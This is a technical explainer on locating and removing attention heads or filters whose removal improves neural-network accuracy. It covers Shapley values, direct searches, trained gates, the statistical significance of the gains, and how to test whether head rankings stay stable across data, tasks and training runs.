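Training can set $w_V$ to b and $w_W$ to c without harming either task. But task A needs $w_U$ to be 0 and task B needs it to be a. The total error is smallest halfway between, at a/2. Suppose that one head carries all of U and nothing else. The errors are then:

| Network | Error on A | Error on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | a²/4 | a²/4 | a²/2 |
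| U head removed | 0 | a² | a² |
| U head removed for task A only | 0 | a²/4 | a²/4 |

The U head is useful overall but harmful for task A. The complete network has the lowest total error that a single set of weights can reach, yet removing the head makes it perfect at A.

The three features don't interact, so the U head's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out effect, which we can measure by switching the head off once instead of averaging over every coalition. If we count a reduction in error as positive, the value is −a²/4 for task A, +3a²/4 for task B and, by linearity, +a²/2 for both together. An engineer who scored the network on A alone would remove the head, but would keep it if they scored both tasks.

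### What the theorems prove and assume

The calculation depends on one head carrying only U. If each head carried a third of every feature, removing one head would also remove a third of the useful V. With a = b, the error on task A would fall only from 0.25a² to 0.22a².

The first theorem, proved by Nguyen and colleagues, shows that training brings each feature's total weight across the heads to its best value and concentrates the feature almost entirely in one head. A head's contribution to a feature is roughly a product of four weights, all of which start close to zero. Each weight grows at a speed proportional to the product of the other three, so a head whose four weights start out twice as large grows eight times as fast. The first head to grow large closes the gap between the feature's total weight and its target, and the others then barely grow. Each feature is equally likely to end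 up in any of the three heads, independently of the other features.

The second theorem follows from this. The head that wins U carries neither V nor W with probability (2/3)², or 4/9, and in that case removing it changes the errors as in the table. Removing it helps task A more often, with probability 2/3, because task A never uses W and so benefits whenever V is in a different head from U.

Both theorems assume very small random starting weights, small training steps, and data without noise or sampling error. The network receives the features ready-made, and its weight matrices are diagonal, so a head can't combine one feature with another.

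The last assumption matters most for real networks. The input reveals the task, because W is always zero in task A. A network that could combine features could therefore ignore U in task A and avoid the compromise. A language model can do something similar by reading its instructions, so conflicts should remain mainly where it has not learned to tell the tasks apart. Nguyen and colleagues present the model as one possible mechanism and do not claim that it explains their results on language models.

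Some real networks show the same trade-off. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, suppressed attention heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The share of captions for which it ranked the right image first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images such as landscapes and portraits, but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on images of code, characters and formulas. Most of that drop came from one of the three sets of such images, a test of reasoning about code, where the share fell from 27.7% to 20.3%.

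### A search that tests removals directly

Nguyen and colleagues looked for harmful heads in three language models with about 3 billion weights each. The tests were arithmetic, writing short programs (MBPP), answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and choosing the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag). For each model and test, the search runs as follows:

1. Set aside a discovery set of 2,000 examples, or 374 for MBPP.
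2. Switch off each head alone and measure accuracy on the discovery set.
3. Keep the ten heads whose removal gives the highest accuracy. If two tie, prefer the one whose removal spoils fewer correct answers.
4. Test all 45 pairs and all 120 sets of three from those ten heads, which makes 165 joint tests.
5. Choose the best set of one to three heads, then measure its effect on separate test examples.

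For the two models with 576 heads, the search takes 741 evaluations of a partial network. Testing every set of three heads would take about 32 million, and drawing 2,040 Shapley samples per head would take 1.2 million.

The table gives accuracy on the separate test examples, in per cent. The last column converts each gain into a number of answers.

| Model | Test | Complete | After removal | Gain in points | Extra correct answers |
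|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40 | 83.50 | 13.10 | 131 of 1,000 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57 | 84.92 | 2.35 | 77 of 3,270 |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75 | 77.05 | 1.29 | 130 of 10,042 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40 | 52.00 | 1.60 | 8 of 500 |
| Qwen2.5 | Arithmetic | 89.50 | 90.90 | 1.40 | 14 of 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 | BoolQ | 80.21 | 82.35 | 2.14 | 70 of 3,270 |
| Qwen2.5 | HellaSwag | 75.02 | 76.66 | 1.63 | 164 of 10,042 |
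| Qwen2.5 | MBPP | 60.40 | 62.20 | 1.80 | 9 of 500 |
| Llama 3.2 | Arithmetic | 68.00 | 74.30 | 6.30 | 63 of 1,000 |
| Llama 3.2 | BoolQ | 78.72 | 81.25 | 2.54 | 83 of 3,270 |
| Llama 3.2 | HellaSwag | 71.64 | 73.78 | 2.14 | 215 of 10,042 |
| Llama 3.2 | MBPP | 47.80 | 53.00 | 5.20 | 26 of 500 |

All twelve repairs raised accuracy on new examples. If the removals had no effect, each would have been about as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it, and the chance of twelve gains out of twelve would be about 1 in 4,096. Small sets of heads whose removal helps therefore seem common, at least in models of this size.

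The largest gain eliminated 44% of SmolLM3's arithmetic errors. SmolLM3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but Nguyen and colleagues turned this off, so the gain might be smaller in normal use. Reading the answers that changed would also help show whether the model calculates better without those heads or only states its answers in a form that the scoring program accepts more often.

Several of the smaller gains rest on very few answers. SmolLM3's 8 extra correct programs on MBPP would be significant at the 5% level only if the removal changed at most 12 results, ten for better and two for worse. Its 130 extra correct answers on HellaSwag would be significant even if the removal changed 4,000 results. The 1.29-point gain on HellaSwag is therefore much stronger evidence that the removal helped than the 1.60-point gain on MBPP.

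The search also picks some heads by luck, especially when the discovery set is small. If removing a head changes 30 of the 374 MBPP results at random, its apparent gain has a standard deviation of about 5.5 results, and the luckiest of 576 such heads would seem to gain about 17 results, or 4.5 percentage points. Only the separate test can show whether a gain is due to luck. The published procedure always removes at least one head, so an engineer should add the option of removing none.

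Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. They have not established whether another discovery set would identify the same heads. Screening heads one at a time can also miss those whose removal helps only in combination, such as two heads that have the same fault.

### Larger searches and trained gates

More elaborate searches can find larger sets of heads. Lin and colleagues compared several on a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads in its image encoder. They suppress a head by cutting the attention it pays to the image to a tenth and shifting the rest to a summary token, rather than replacing its output with zero. The simplest method suppresses each head alone, then suppresses together all the heads whose suppression improved the results. A genetic algorithm starts with random sets of heads and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. The third method trains a gate for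 each head. The table gives average recall, which is the mean of how often the right image appears in the top 1, 5 and 10 results.

| Method | Recall on test images |
|---|---|
| Complete network | 81.1% |
| All heads that help individually | 82.6% |
| Genetic algorithm | 83.8% |
| Trained gates | 84.3% |

Testing heads one at a time gave roughly half the gain of the more elaborate methods. On an English CLIP model of the same size, the genetic algorithm and the gates gave similar results, but the genetic algorithm took 4 GPU hours and the gates took 0.3. An engineer who can run gradients through the network has little reason to choose the genetic algorithm.

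Trained gates also work on language models. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained one gate per attention head in four Llama 3 models, leaving the original weights unchanged. Training took minutes. They trained the gates twice, once with a slight push towards open and once with a slight push towards closed. The push determines whether a gate opens or closes when its head makes no difference. A head counts as interfering if its gate closes even when pushed towards open.

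The interfering heads vary from run to run. On questions about syntax and common sense, between 22% and 59% of a model's heads interfered in at least one of ten runs with different random starts, but no more than 0.6% did so in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the same head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. An engineer should therefore test the heads from one run as a set rather than combine heads from different runs.

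*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of gates to reduce overconfidence. The method trains the gates separately on answers the model got wrong with high confidence and answers it got right with high confidence. It then switches off six to eight heads that either support the confident errors or fail to support the correct answers. It typically needs fewer than 50 examples. In tests on three models, it made confidence match accuracy more closely and left accuracy about the same.

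However, Ren and colleagues rank each candidate by the larger of its two gate values. Nam and colleagues treat a gate that closes both times as the clearest sign of interference, but a head with such a gate would come last in this ranking. The method may therefore reduce overconfidence without removing the most harmful heads.

When only a few heads matter, an engineer can also save evaluations by switching off several at once. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this idea to find the heads that a task depends on. A greedy search that removes one head and then retests all the others needs about 1,728 evaluations to choose three heads out of 576. Compressed sensing instead removes several heads together and estimates each head's effect with a regression that sets most effects to zero. An engineer could use the same regression to look for harmful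 heads, since it estimates the sign of each effect. It assumes that the effect of removing several heads is the sum of their individual effects, so it would do poorly when components correct or duplicate one another.

### Choosing what to remove is a way of fitting data

An improvement after removal doesn't prove that the removed components had a fault. The clearest evidence is Ancona and colleagues' experiment with untrained networks, whose units had not learned anything yet. Pruning alone brought the best of these networks to 50% accuracy on handwritten digits. Ancona and colleagues write that pruning acted as optimisation. Each network had 4,096 units to keep or remove, which gave the procedure enough freedom to find a network that partly fits the task.

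The same thing can happen in a trained network. Lin and colleagues' effective sets typically contained 30% to 40% of CLIP's heads. It seems unlikely that so many heads are harmful in general, so the search more likely adapted CLIP to ordinary photographs by switching heads on or off. That would also explain the losses on images of code.

A search with this much freedom can also fit chance patterns in its discovery data. In the last 30% of the genetic algorithm's rounds, the score on the discovery images kept rising while performance on test images levelled off. The three-head limit in Nguyen and colleagues' search reduces this risk because it leaves far fewer sets to choose from.

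A repair that works by fitting data is still worth having if the gain holds on new examples, but the engineer should compare it with other ways of fitting the same data, such as fine-tuning a few weights. Such a repair is also much weaker evidence that a particular head causes the fault.

### When values of either sign lead to a gain

Shapley values can mislead a repair if they were computed for a different model from the one being repaired. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) studied StarCoder2, a family of code-completion models. They trained a separate classifier to predict, from the attention patterns of StarCoder2's heads, whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java code correctly. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task.

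They then computed SHAP values, which are Shapley values for the inputs of a predictive model. A positive value means a head's attention pattern made the classifier more likely to predict a correct completion. To see whether the same heads affect StarCoder2 itself, Katzy and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of them on 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong.

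Removing a few heads with extreme values raised accuracy whether the values were positive or negative, so the sign doesn't show whether a head helps. The largest net gain was 271 correct completions, for the biggest model on predicting where a line of code ends.

Removing many heads made performance collapse. On the same task, the smallest model, which has 720 heads, collapsed after losing 400 heads with positive SHAP values or 200 with negative ones. For text strings in the code, it collapsed after losing 200 or 100, respectively. Removing random heads, or heads with values near zero, caused a more gradual decline. The size of a SHAP value therefore helped identify influential heads, but its sign did not show which ones to remove.

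Katzy and colleagues suggest that groups of heads compete to produce the answer, and that removing a few heads settles the competition, though this stops working once too many are gone. They say this needs more research. The Shapley values measure what helps the classifier, as with the probe D'Souza used to look for stereotypes.

The gain of 271 may also disappear in normal use, because half of the test cases were ones the model had got wrong. Suppose the removal corrects 35% of the wrong completions and spoils 7.9% of the right ones, which gives the same net gain. If the model normally gets 90% of completions right, this removal would lower its accuracy by 3.6 points. An engineer should measure a repair on the mix of cases that occur in normal use.

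### Choosing a head for each question

If a head helps on some inputs and hurts on others, the best repair switches it off only where it hurts. In the task-conflict model, removing the U head for task A alone halves the total error, while removing it for both tasks doubles it. Held and Yang apply the same principle when they use a separate list of heads for each language.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, apply it to single questions with a method called SPRINT. They first removed heads one at a time from four language models and tested each version on 500 mathematics problems. Some heads were essential. In three of the models, removing a certain head from the first layer brought accuracy close to zero. Other removals seemed to help, including one that raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on counting and probability by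 16 points.

That gain is weak evidence because it amounts to only six more correct answers on the test's 38 problems of this type. There were 48 versions of the model with one head removed. If each removal changed ten of the 38 answers at random, we would expect the best version to gain about seven correct answers.

SPRINT therefore learns from a larger set of 1,500 training problems. For each problem, it records which heads can be removed to produce a correct answer. It then represents problems and heads as points in the same space, and training moves each problem closer to the heads whose removal solves it. For a new problem, SPRINT finds the N nearest heads and generates N answers, each with a different one of those heads removed.

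On two collections of mathematics problems, SPRINT solved more than ordinary repeated sampling for nearly all values of N. It also beat choosing randomly among the heads whose removal had solved the most training problems. But a problem counts as solved if any of the N answers is correct, and a user wouldn't know which one that is. With several attempts, a method can score well just by producing more varied answers, even if no head is harmful.

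The result for N = 1 is better evidence, because SPRINT then has to choose one head and give one answer. SPRINT beat the baseline there too, although the baseline sampled its answers with some randomness while SPRINT always chose the most likely next word. A fairer baseline would be the complete model also choosing the most likely word each time.

### When a direct search is enough

An engineer who expects to remove only a few heads should start with a direct search. For XLM-R's 144 heads, the two-stage search would take about 310 evaluations, or five minutes at one second each, compared with 3.4 days for Shapley values. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter report no Shapley values for their models, so it is unclear whether the faster search loses any accuracy. Running both on XLM-R would help show whether it does, and would take only about five minutes longer than computing the Shapley values alone.

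If no single removal helps, the next step is to test every pair, which reveals any two heads that duplicate a fault. Testing all 10,296 pairs in a model with 144 heads takes less than three hours, but testing all 165,600 pairs in a model with 576 heads takes 46 hours.

Shapley values are worth computing when three or more components may share the fault. Testing every set of three among 144 heads would take 5.6 days, longer than estimating the Shapley values, and testing larger sets is infeasible. As in the shared-fault game, three heads that each introduce the same error and do nothing else all have negative Shapley values. To detect them, the engineer should run complete random orders. Stopping each order at half of the heads, as Held and Yang do, would shrink the average harm measured for each of the three heads to about a quarter, because at least one of the other two is usually still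 on when a head is removed.

Shapley values are also useful when an engineer must remove many components and has too little data to fine-tune the network afterwards. A direct search can test only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, and it shortlists components by testing them in a nearly complete network. The Shapley ranking's main advantage was consistency, both in pruning with 100 images and in removing backdoors.

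## Checking that the ranking holds on other data and other runs

Repeating a Shapley measurement gives somewhat different values, and the remedy depends on what changed. Two measurements can differ in the random orders, the examples used for scoring, the task or language, or the training run that produced the network. Drawing more orders reduces only the error that comes from the orders. It can't correct for a sample of 512 examples that happens to make a useful head look harmful. Changing one thing at a time shows how much of the list of harmful components survives each change.

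### Measuring agreement

Most studies compare rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For $n$ components without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks. Every component counts, including the many with values near zero, whose order is mostly noise. The correlation can therefore be low when two measurements agree on everything that matters, or high when they disagree on what to remove. The table shows an example of each for a network with 144 heads, where the engineer plans to remove the six lowest.

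| How the two rankings compare | Rank correlation | Heads on both removal lists |
|---|---|---|
| The six lowest and six highest heads keep their places, and the other 132 are in random order | 0.23 | 6 of 6 |
| The six lowest heads swap places with the next six, and all others keep their places | 0.999 | 0 of 6 |

A repair depends on the removal list, so comparing the lists directly is better. The usual measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of six that share five contain seven different heads, so their overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. Two random lists of six from 144 heads would share 6 × 6/144 = 0.25 heads on average. They would share at least one head 23% of the time and at least two only 2% of the time, so sharing five is very unlikely to happen by chance.

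However, random lists can be too weak a baseline. If the heads that matter are concentrated in a few layers, two lists can overlap more than expected by chance just because both contain many heads from those layers. A stricter baseline uses random lists with as many heads from each layer as the real lists have.

Overlap also doesn't measure how much the unshared heads matter. The engineer can test this by applying each list to the network separately and comparing the results on the same fresh examples. If the gains are equal, either list will work for the repair, even though the measurements don't establish that a particular head is at fault.

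Signs need three categories (useful, harmful and undecided), because some heads are still undecided when sampling ends. A head that goes from harmful to undecided may simply need more samples, but a change from confidently harmful to confidently useful shows that at least one measurement is wrong or that the conditions differ.

### New random orders

Held and Yang found the same harmful heads in three separate runs. This is encouraging, but three runs can easily miss variation. If one run in five gave an unusual list, all three runs would still give the usual one about half the time. Held and Yang mention only the sampling as changing between runs, so the result doesn't show that the list would hold for other examples or another trained model.

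The rank correlation of 0.988 that Ghorbani and Zou found between fast and slow estimates for SqueezeNet still leaves room for movement. Rearranging Spearman's formula gives the typical difference between a component's two ranks, as a root mean square:

$$d_{\text{typical}}\approx n\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{6}}$$

For 2,976 filters and a correlation of 0.988, this is 133 places. Most of the movement is probably among filters with values near zero, where it does little harm, but the correlation doesn't show whether the same 100 filters stayed at the top. The fast values also explained 97.5% of the variance in the slow ones. A few filters with large values can dominate that figure, so it gives little information about the small negative values that matter for repair.

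The top of a ranking may be less reliable than the signs. In their 2022 preprint, Held and Yang looked for heads that were among the 20 most valuable in each of 15 languages. They found two, led by the eighth head in layer four. In the 2023 published version, they used the same definition but named four, led by the ninth head in layer two. In both versions, they describe the leading head as connecting words in one sentence with near-synonyms in the other. They don't explain the change in the published version, and its accuracy figures and numbers of removed heads are the same as in the preprint.

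One possible reason is early stopping, which leaves the ranks of valuable heads uncertain. It is also hard for a head to rank in the top 20 for all 15 languages. Even with an independent 95% chance of making each list, a head would make all 15 only 46% of the time. A correction or a change in the analysis could also explain the difference, so the difference is weak evidence about the method.

An engineer can test the effect of the orders by keeping the network and examples fixed and running the estimate again with new orders. If the first run didn't use early stopping, the engineer can instead split its orders in half and compare the estimates from each half, which requires no new evaluations. These estimates will agree less than those from two full runs would, because each uses half as many samples.

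### New evaluation examples

A small gain from removing one head can be luck, just like a small gain from a finished repair. If the removal corrects 10 of 512 answers and makes 5 others wrong, accuracy rises by almost one point, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 30% of the time. With the same proportions, that probability would fall below 5% only with about 1,400 examples.

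Shapley values have the same problem. By linearity, a head's value for accuracy is the average of its values on the individual examples. Even with unlimited orders, its standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's values across examples and $m$ is the number of examples.

Suppose a head has a value of −0.2 on 10% of examples, +0.2 on 7.5%, and zero on the rest. Its average is −0.005 and its standard deviation is 0.084. With 512 examples, the standard error is 0.0037, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.012 to +0.002. Sampling more random orders would not settle whether the head's average is positive or negative. The engineer would need about 1,100 examples to make the standard error half the size of the average.

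The engineer can measure this error without running the network again by saving one bit per example for each partial network, recording whether the answer was right. For XLM-R, with about 294,000 evaluations of 512 examples, this takes only 19 megabytes. The bootstrap then draws 512 examples at random from the original 512, allowing repeats, and recomputes every value from the saved bits. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often each head is on the removal list. Resampling the orders in the same way also includes the error from using a random sample of orders.

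Another option is to use new examples throughout the sampling. For Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou drew a new random batch of 128 images from a pool of 25,000 for each order. The confidence interval around their average therefore reflects variation in both the orders and the images, whereas Held and Yang's covers only the orders. Changing the batch makes each sample noisier but doesn't require more evaluations, and the final value describes the whole pool instead of one small set.

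Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a condition under which a list of the top $k$ heads is exactly right. With $n$ heads and $m$ independent measurements of each, every estimated score is within

$$\eta=\nu\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{m}}$$

of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\nu$ limits how widely single measurements vary. The list is then correct if the true scores of the heads ranked $k$ and $k+1$ differ by more than $2\eta$.

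The same argument applies to leave-one-out effects on accuracy, for which $\nu=1$ is always safe. With 144 heads, 512 examples and $\delta=0.1$, the required gap is 0.35, or 35 percentage points of accuracy. Real gaps are far smaller, so the condition is too strict to certify a removal list. It does show that a cut at a large gap tends to be more stable than one through a long run of nearly equal values, which will move when the examples change.

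Experiments in the same paper also show how a stability test can succeed trivially. Li and colleagues searched the 384 heads of the language model Pythia-410M for small sets that made its answers respond to how often certain symbols appeared in the prompt. They chose heads by removing them and replacing their outputs, not by Shapley value. When the order of the symbols was fixed, repeated runs selected the same heads, but only because every run used the same prompts. When the symbols were shuffled, the three recorded lists contained about seven heads each, and the least similar pair had an overlap of 5/9, as two lists of seven would if they shared five heads.

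### Other tasks and languages

Changing the task or language can change a head's true value, so the engineer has to separate real differences from sampling error. Held and Yang found that head values on XNLI correlated strongly between all languages except Swahili. The Swahili result is more convincing because they used translations of the same 512 sentence pairs for every language.

But shared examples also make the other languages look more alike. If the 512 pairs happen to make a head look harmful, they may do so in every translation. So the fifth head of layer six has a negative value in 14 languages, but these are not 14 independent confirmations. An engineer could check this by using different pairs for each language and comparing the correlations.

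Ghorbani and Zou found a rank correlation of only 0.3 between filters' Shapley values for clean accuracy and for adversarial attacks on Inception-v3. The correlation is low partly because they subtracted clean accuracy in the attack score. Comparing clean accuracy with the attack's success rate alone would show more directly whether the same filters contribute to both.

A filter can also have little effect on overall accuracy but be essential for one class. Ghorbani and Zou ranked filters by their value for recognising single classes, such as zebras or carousels, after excluding the 20% that mattered most for overall accuracy. Removing the top 20 carousel filters reduced accuracy on carousels to 8%, or two of 25 test images. Removing 40 such filters for a class left overall accuracy intact. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so losing one completely would lower average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage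 points, and a ranking based on the average can easily miss such damage.

*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) has the largest comparison across tasks. It used unsigned gradient scores to rank the 4,608 attention heads of OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion weights, on 14 tasks.

The rankings had a positive, statistically significant correlation for every pair of tasks, but with 4,608 heads, even a correlation of 0.04 is significant at the 1% level. The number of solved examples in the prompt also changed the ranking. For the same task, the correlation between rankings with zero, one and five examples averaged 0.37 to 0.41.

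COPA and Winogrande, two tests of everyday reasoning, each had their lowest correlation, 0.13, with the reading task ReCoRD. Yet ReCoRD shared 71% of its top 30% of heads with COPA and 76% with Winogrande, when chance would give 30%. Rank correlation can hide agreement on the important heads, but these figures are still hard to reconcile. If 71% of the top group were shared and the order were otherwise random, the correlation should be about 0.37. To get 0.13, the heads within the groups would have to be ranked in partly opposite orders. A programming mistake could also produce a misleading correlation, such as correlating two sorted lists of head numbers instead of each head's two ranks. The overlap is easier to interpret and less prone to mistakes.

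Bansal and colleagues also tested the rankings on other tasks. Removing half of the heads barely affected accuracy on COPA, Winogrande or ReCoRD, whether the ranking came from the same task or another one. Removing 70% using the ReCoRD ranking sharply reduced accuracy on COPA and Winogrande when the prompt contained no examples. The test at 50% can't show whether a ranking carries over to other tasks, because accuracy could also hold up if the model had so many spare heads that the choice of heads didn't matter.

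To test whether a list of heads carries over to another task, the engineer has to apply it unchanged, because choosing new heads for the second task shows only that the method works there too. Li and colleagues selected eight heads using prompts made of symbols, then removed the same heads while Pythia-410M judged which of two statements was supported by more reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 points for random lists with the same number of heads in each layer, so the selected heads also mattered on a task they weren't chosen for. Lists sometimes carried over less well when the order of the symbols changed. Eight heads chosen for one order could reproduce most of the effect in another, or leave the model further from that effect than before.

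### New training runs

A head's number has no meaning across independently trained models, so head five in layer six may do something different in each. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with all their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour. The random starting weights determine which head learns which function.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from weights that already give each head a role, and it usually changes them only a little. If an engineer fine-tunes XLM-R several times from the same checkpoint, head five is still recognisably the same head in each run, so the engineer can compare the lists by head number. The runs differ in their seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples.

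This comparison would also help explain why Held and Yang's heads are harmful. A head that harms every fine-tuned copy probably became harmful during the original multilingual training, or conflicts with the task itself. A head that harms only one copy is more likely to have become harmful by chance during fine-tuning. Computing Shapley values for each copy would take days, but leave-one-out effects take 145 evaluations per copy. At one second per evaluation, ten copies would need about 24 minutes, plus fine-tuning time.

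Some published seed tests don't vary training at all. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, pruned BERT's heads with five random seeds, but they used public checkpoints that others had already trained. The seeds probably changed which examples they used to score the heads, 32 by default. On QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, they removed heads by a gradient ranking:

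| Heads removed | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.6% | 0.1 points |
| 30% | 88.3% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 80.8% | 3.5 points |

The choice of seed made little difference when few heads were removed, but a large one when 50% were. Choi and colleagues roughly halved the spread across seeds at 50%, to 1.7 points, by combining the gradient with a measure of how widely each head distributes its attention. Their results for LLaMA-2-7B are less usable because, on two of the three tasks, the reported standard deviation is 1% of the accuracy in every row, which is very unlikely for measured variation.

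Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that different seeds led to the same selection of heads. Held and Yang cite *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020), which raised this problem, as evidence that pruning with repeated fine-tuning gives inconsistent results, because many different sub-networks perform equally well once trained. They contrast this with the consistency of their own lists, but their three runs tested the sampling with the trained weights fixed, while the earlier result concerns what happens when the weights change.

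To compare independently trained models, one first has to match their heads by what they do. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 small designs similar to GPT-2. They trained each design with two to eight layers 50 times from different random starts, and each 12-layer design five times. Their matching works as follows:

1. Run both models on the same 100 prompts and record how much attention each head pays from every word to every other.
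2. Compare each head in one model with every head in the same layer of the other, using the cosine similarity of their attention patterns. This is 1 for patterns that are identical up to scale and 0 for patterns with nothing in common.
3. Average over the prompts and take the best match.
4. Repeat for all the other training runs and average the results to get the head's stability.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in other deep models. Removing single heads showed that, in later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more for predicting text than other heads in the same layer, although these correlations were small and noisy. If XLM-R behaves similarly, the fifth head in layer six, halfway up its 12 layers, may have no close counterpart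 in a retrained copy.

Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can have some similarity, and a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. In these models a word can attend only to itself and earlier words, so in every head the first word attends entirely to itself. Suppose one head always attends to the current word and another to the previous one. Their similarity is 0.20 on a five-word prompt and 0.02 on a 50-word prompt, because they agree only on the first word. This may explain part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found with longer prompts.

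Taking the best match raises the scores further, especially where heads within a layer resemble one another. Bali and colleagues found that heads were most alike in the early and late layers, which are also the most stable. Some of that stability may come from having many similar candidates. An engineer who wants to compare Shapley values should match the heads one to one, so that no two heads share a partner, and report how similar the unmatched pairs are.

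Changing the training method can make heads more reproducible. Bali and colleagues replaced the optimiser Adam with AdamW, which also pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step (weight decay). Heads became clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, and the models predicted text about as well as before. Because the change is made during training, it doesn't help someone repairing a finished model.

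The combined signal that passes from layer to layer was also more stable than the individual heads. Layers have a fixed order, so they can be compared across training runs without first matching them up. Layer rankings may therefore carry over better than head rankings, but these experiments didn't test that.

None of the Shapley studies described so far measured whether a ranking holds across training seeds. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet, but they added dropout. They compared only the spread of the values, which were closer to zero with dropout, and the effects of removing filters. Fekete and Bjerva came closer by comparing groups of grammatical constructions between BERT and RoBERTa. Their comparison doesn't require matching heads between the models, but the models also differ in their training data and methods. These studies therefore provide no evidence that harmful heads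 recur after retraining, so a published list of head numbers should be used only with the checkpoint it came from.

An engineer who retrains a network can repeat the whole repair on each retrained copy instead of matching heads between copies. The procedure is reliable if it finds harmful heads and improves accuracy on fresh data in most of the copies, even if those heads have different indices and functions each time.

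### A checklist for ranking stability

1. Decide what the list has to hold for: the same network on new data, another language or task, a new fine-tuning run, or a network trained from scratch. Test only the changes that will occur in use.
2. Repeat the estimate with new orders on the same examples. Sort the components in each run into harmful, useful and undecided, and keep sampling any whose confident sign reverses.
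3. Save the result for every example and use the bootstrap to find how often each component makes the list. Treat those that often drop out as undecided.
4. Repeat the estimate on a second set of examples that shares none with the first. Check that the prompts really differ before counting agreement as evidence.
5. For another task, language or group, apply the original list unchanged, then compare it with a list made for the new condition. Use different examples for each condition at least once.
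6. After new fine-tuning from the same checkpoint, compare components by number across at least three seeds. Start with leave-one-out effects if Shapley values would take too long.
7. After training from scratch, match components by function or repeat the whole repair. Never reuse the old numbers.
8. Report the length of each list, the number of shared components and the number expected by chance, using random lists with the same number from each layer. Give the rank correlation only alongside these figures.
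9. Test every list on the same fresh examples. If the lists disagree about a component, remove it only if doing so improves the score there, then confirm the final choice on data that played no part in it.
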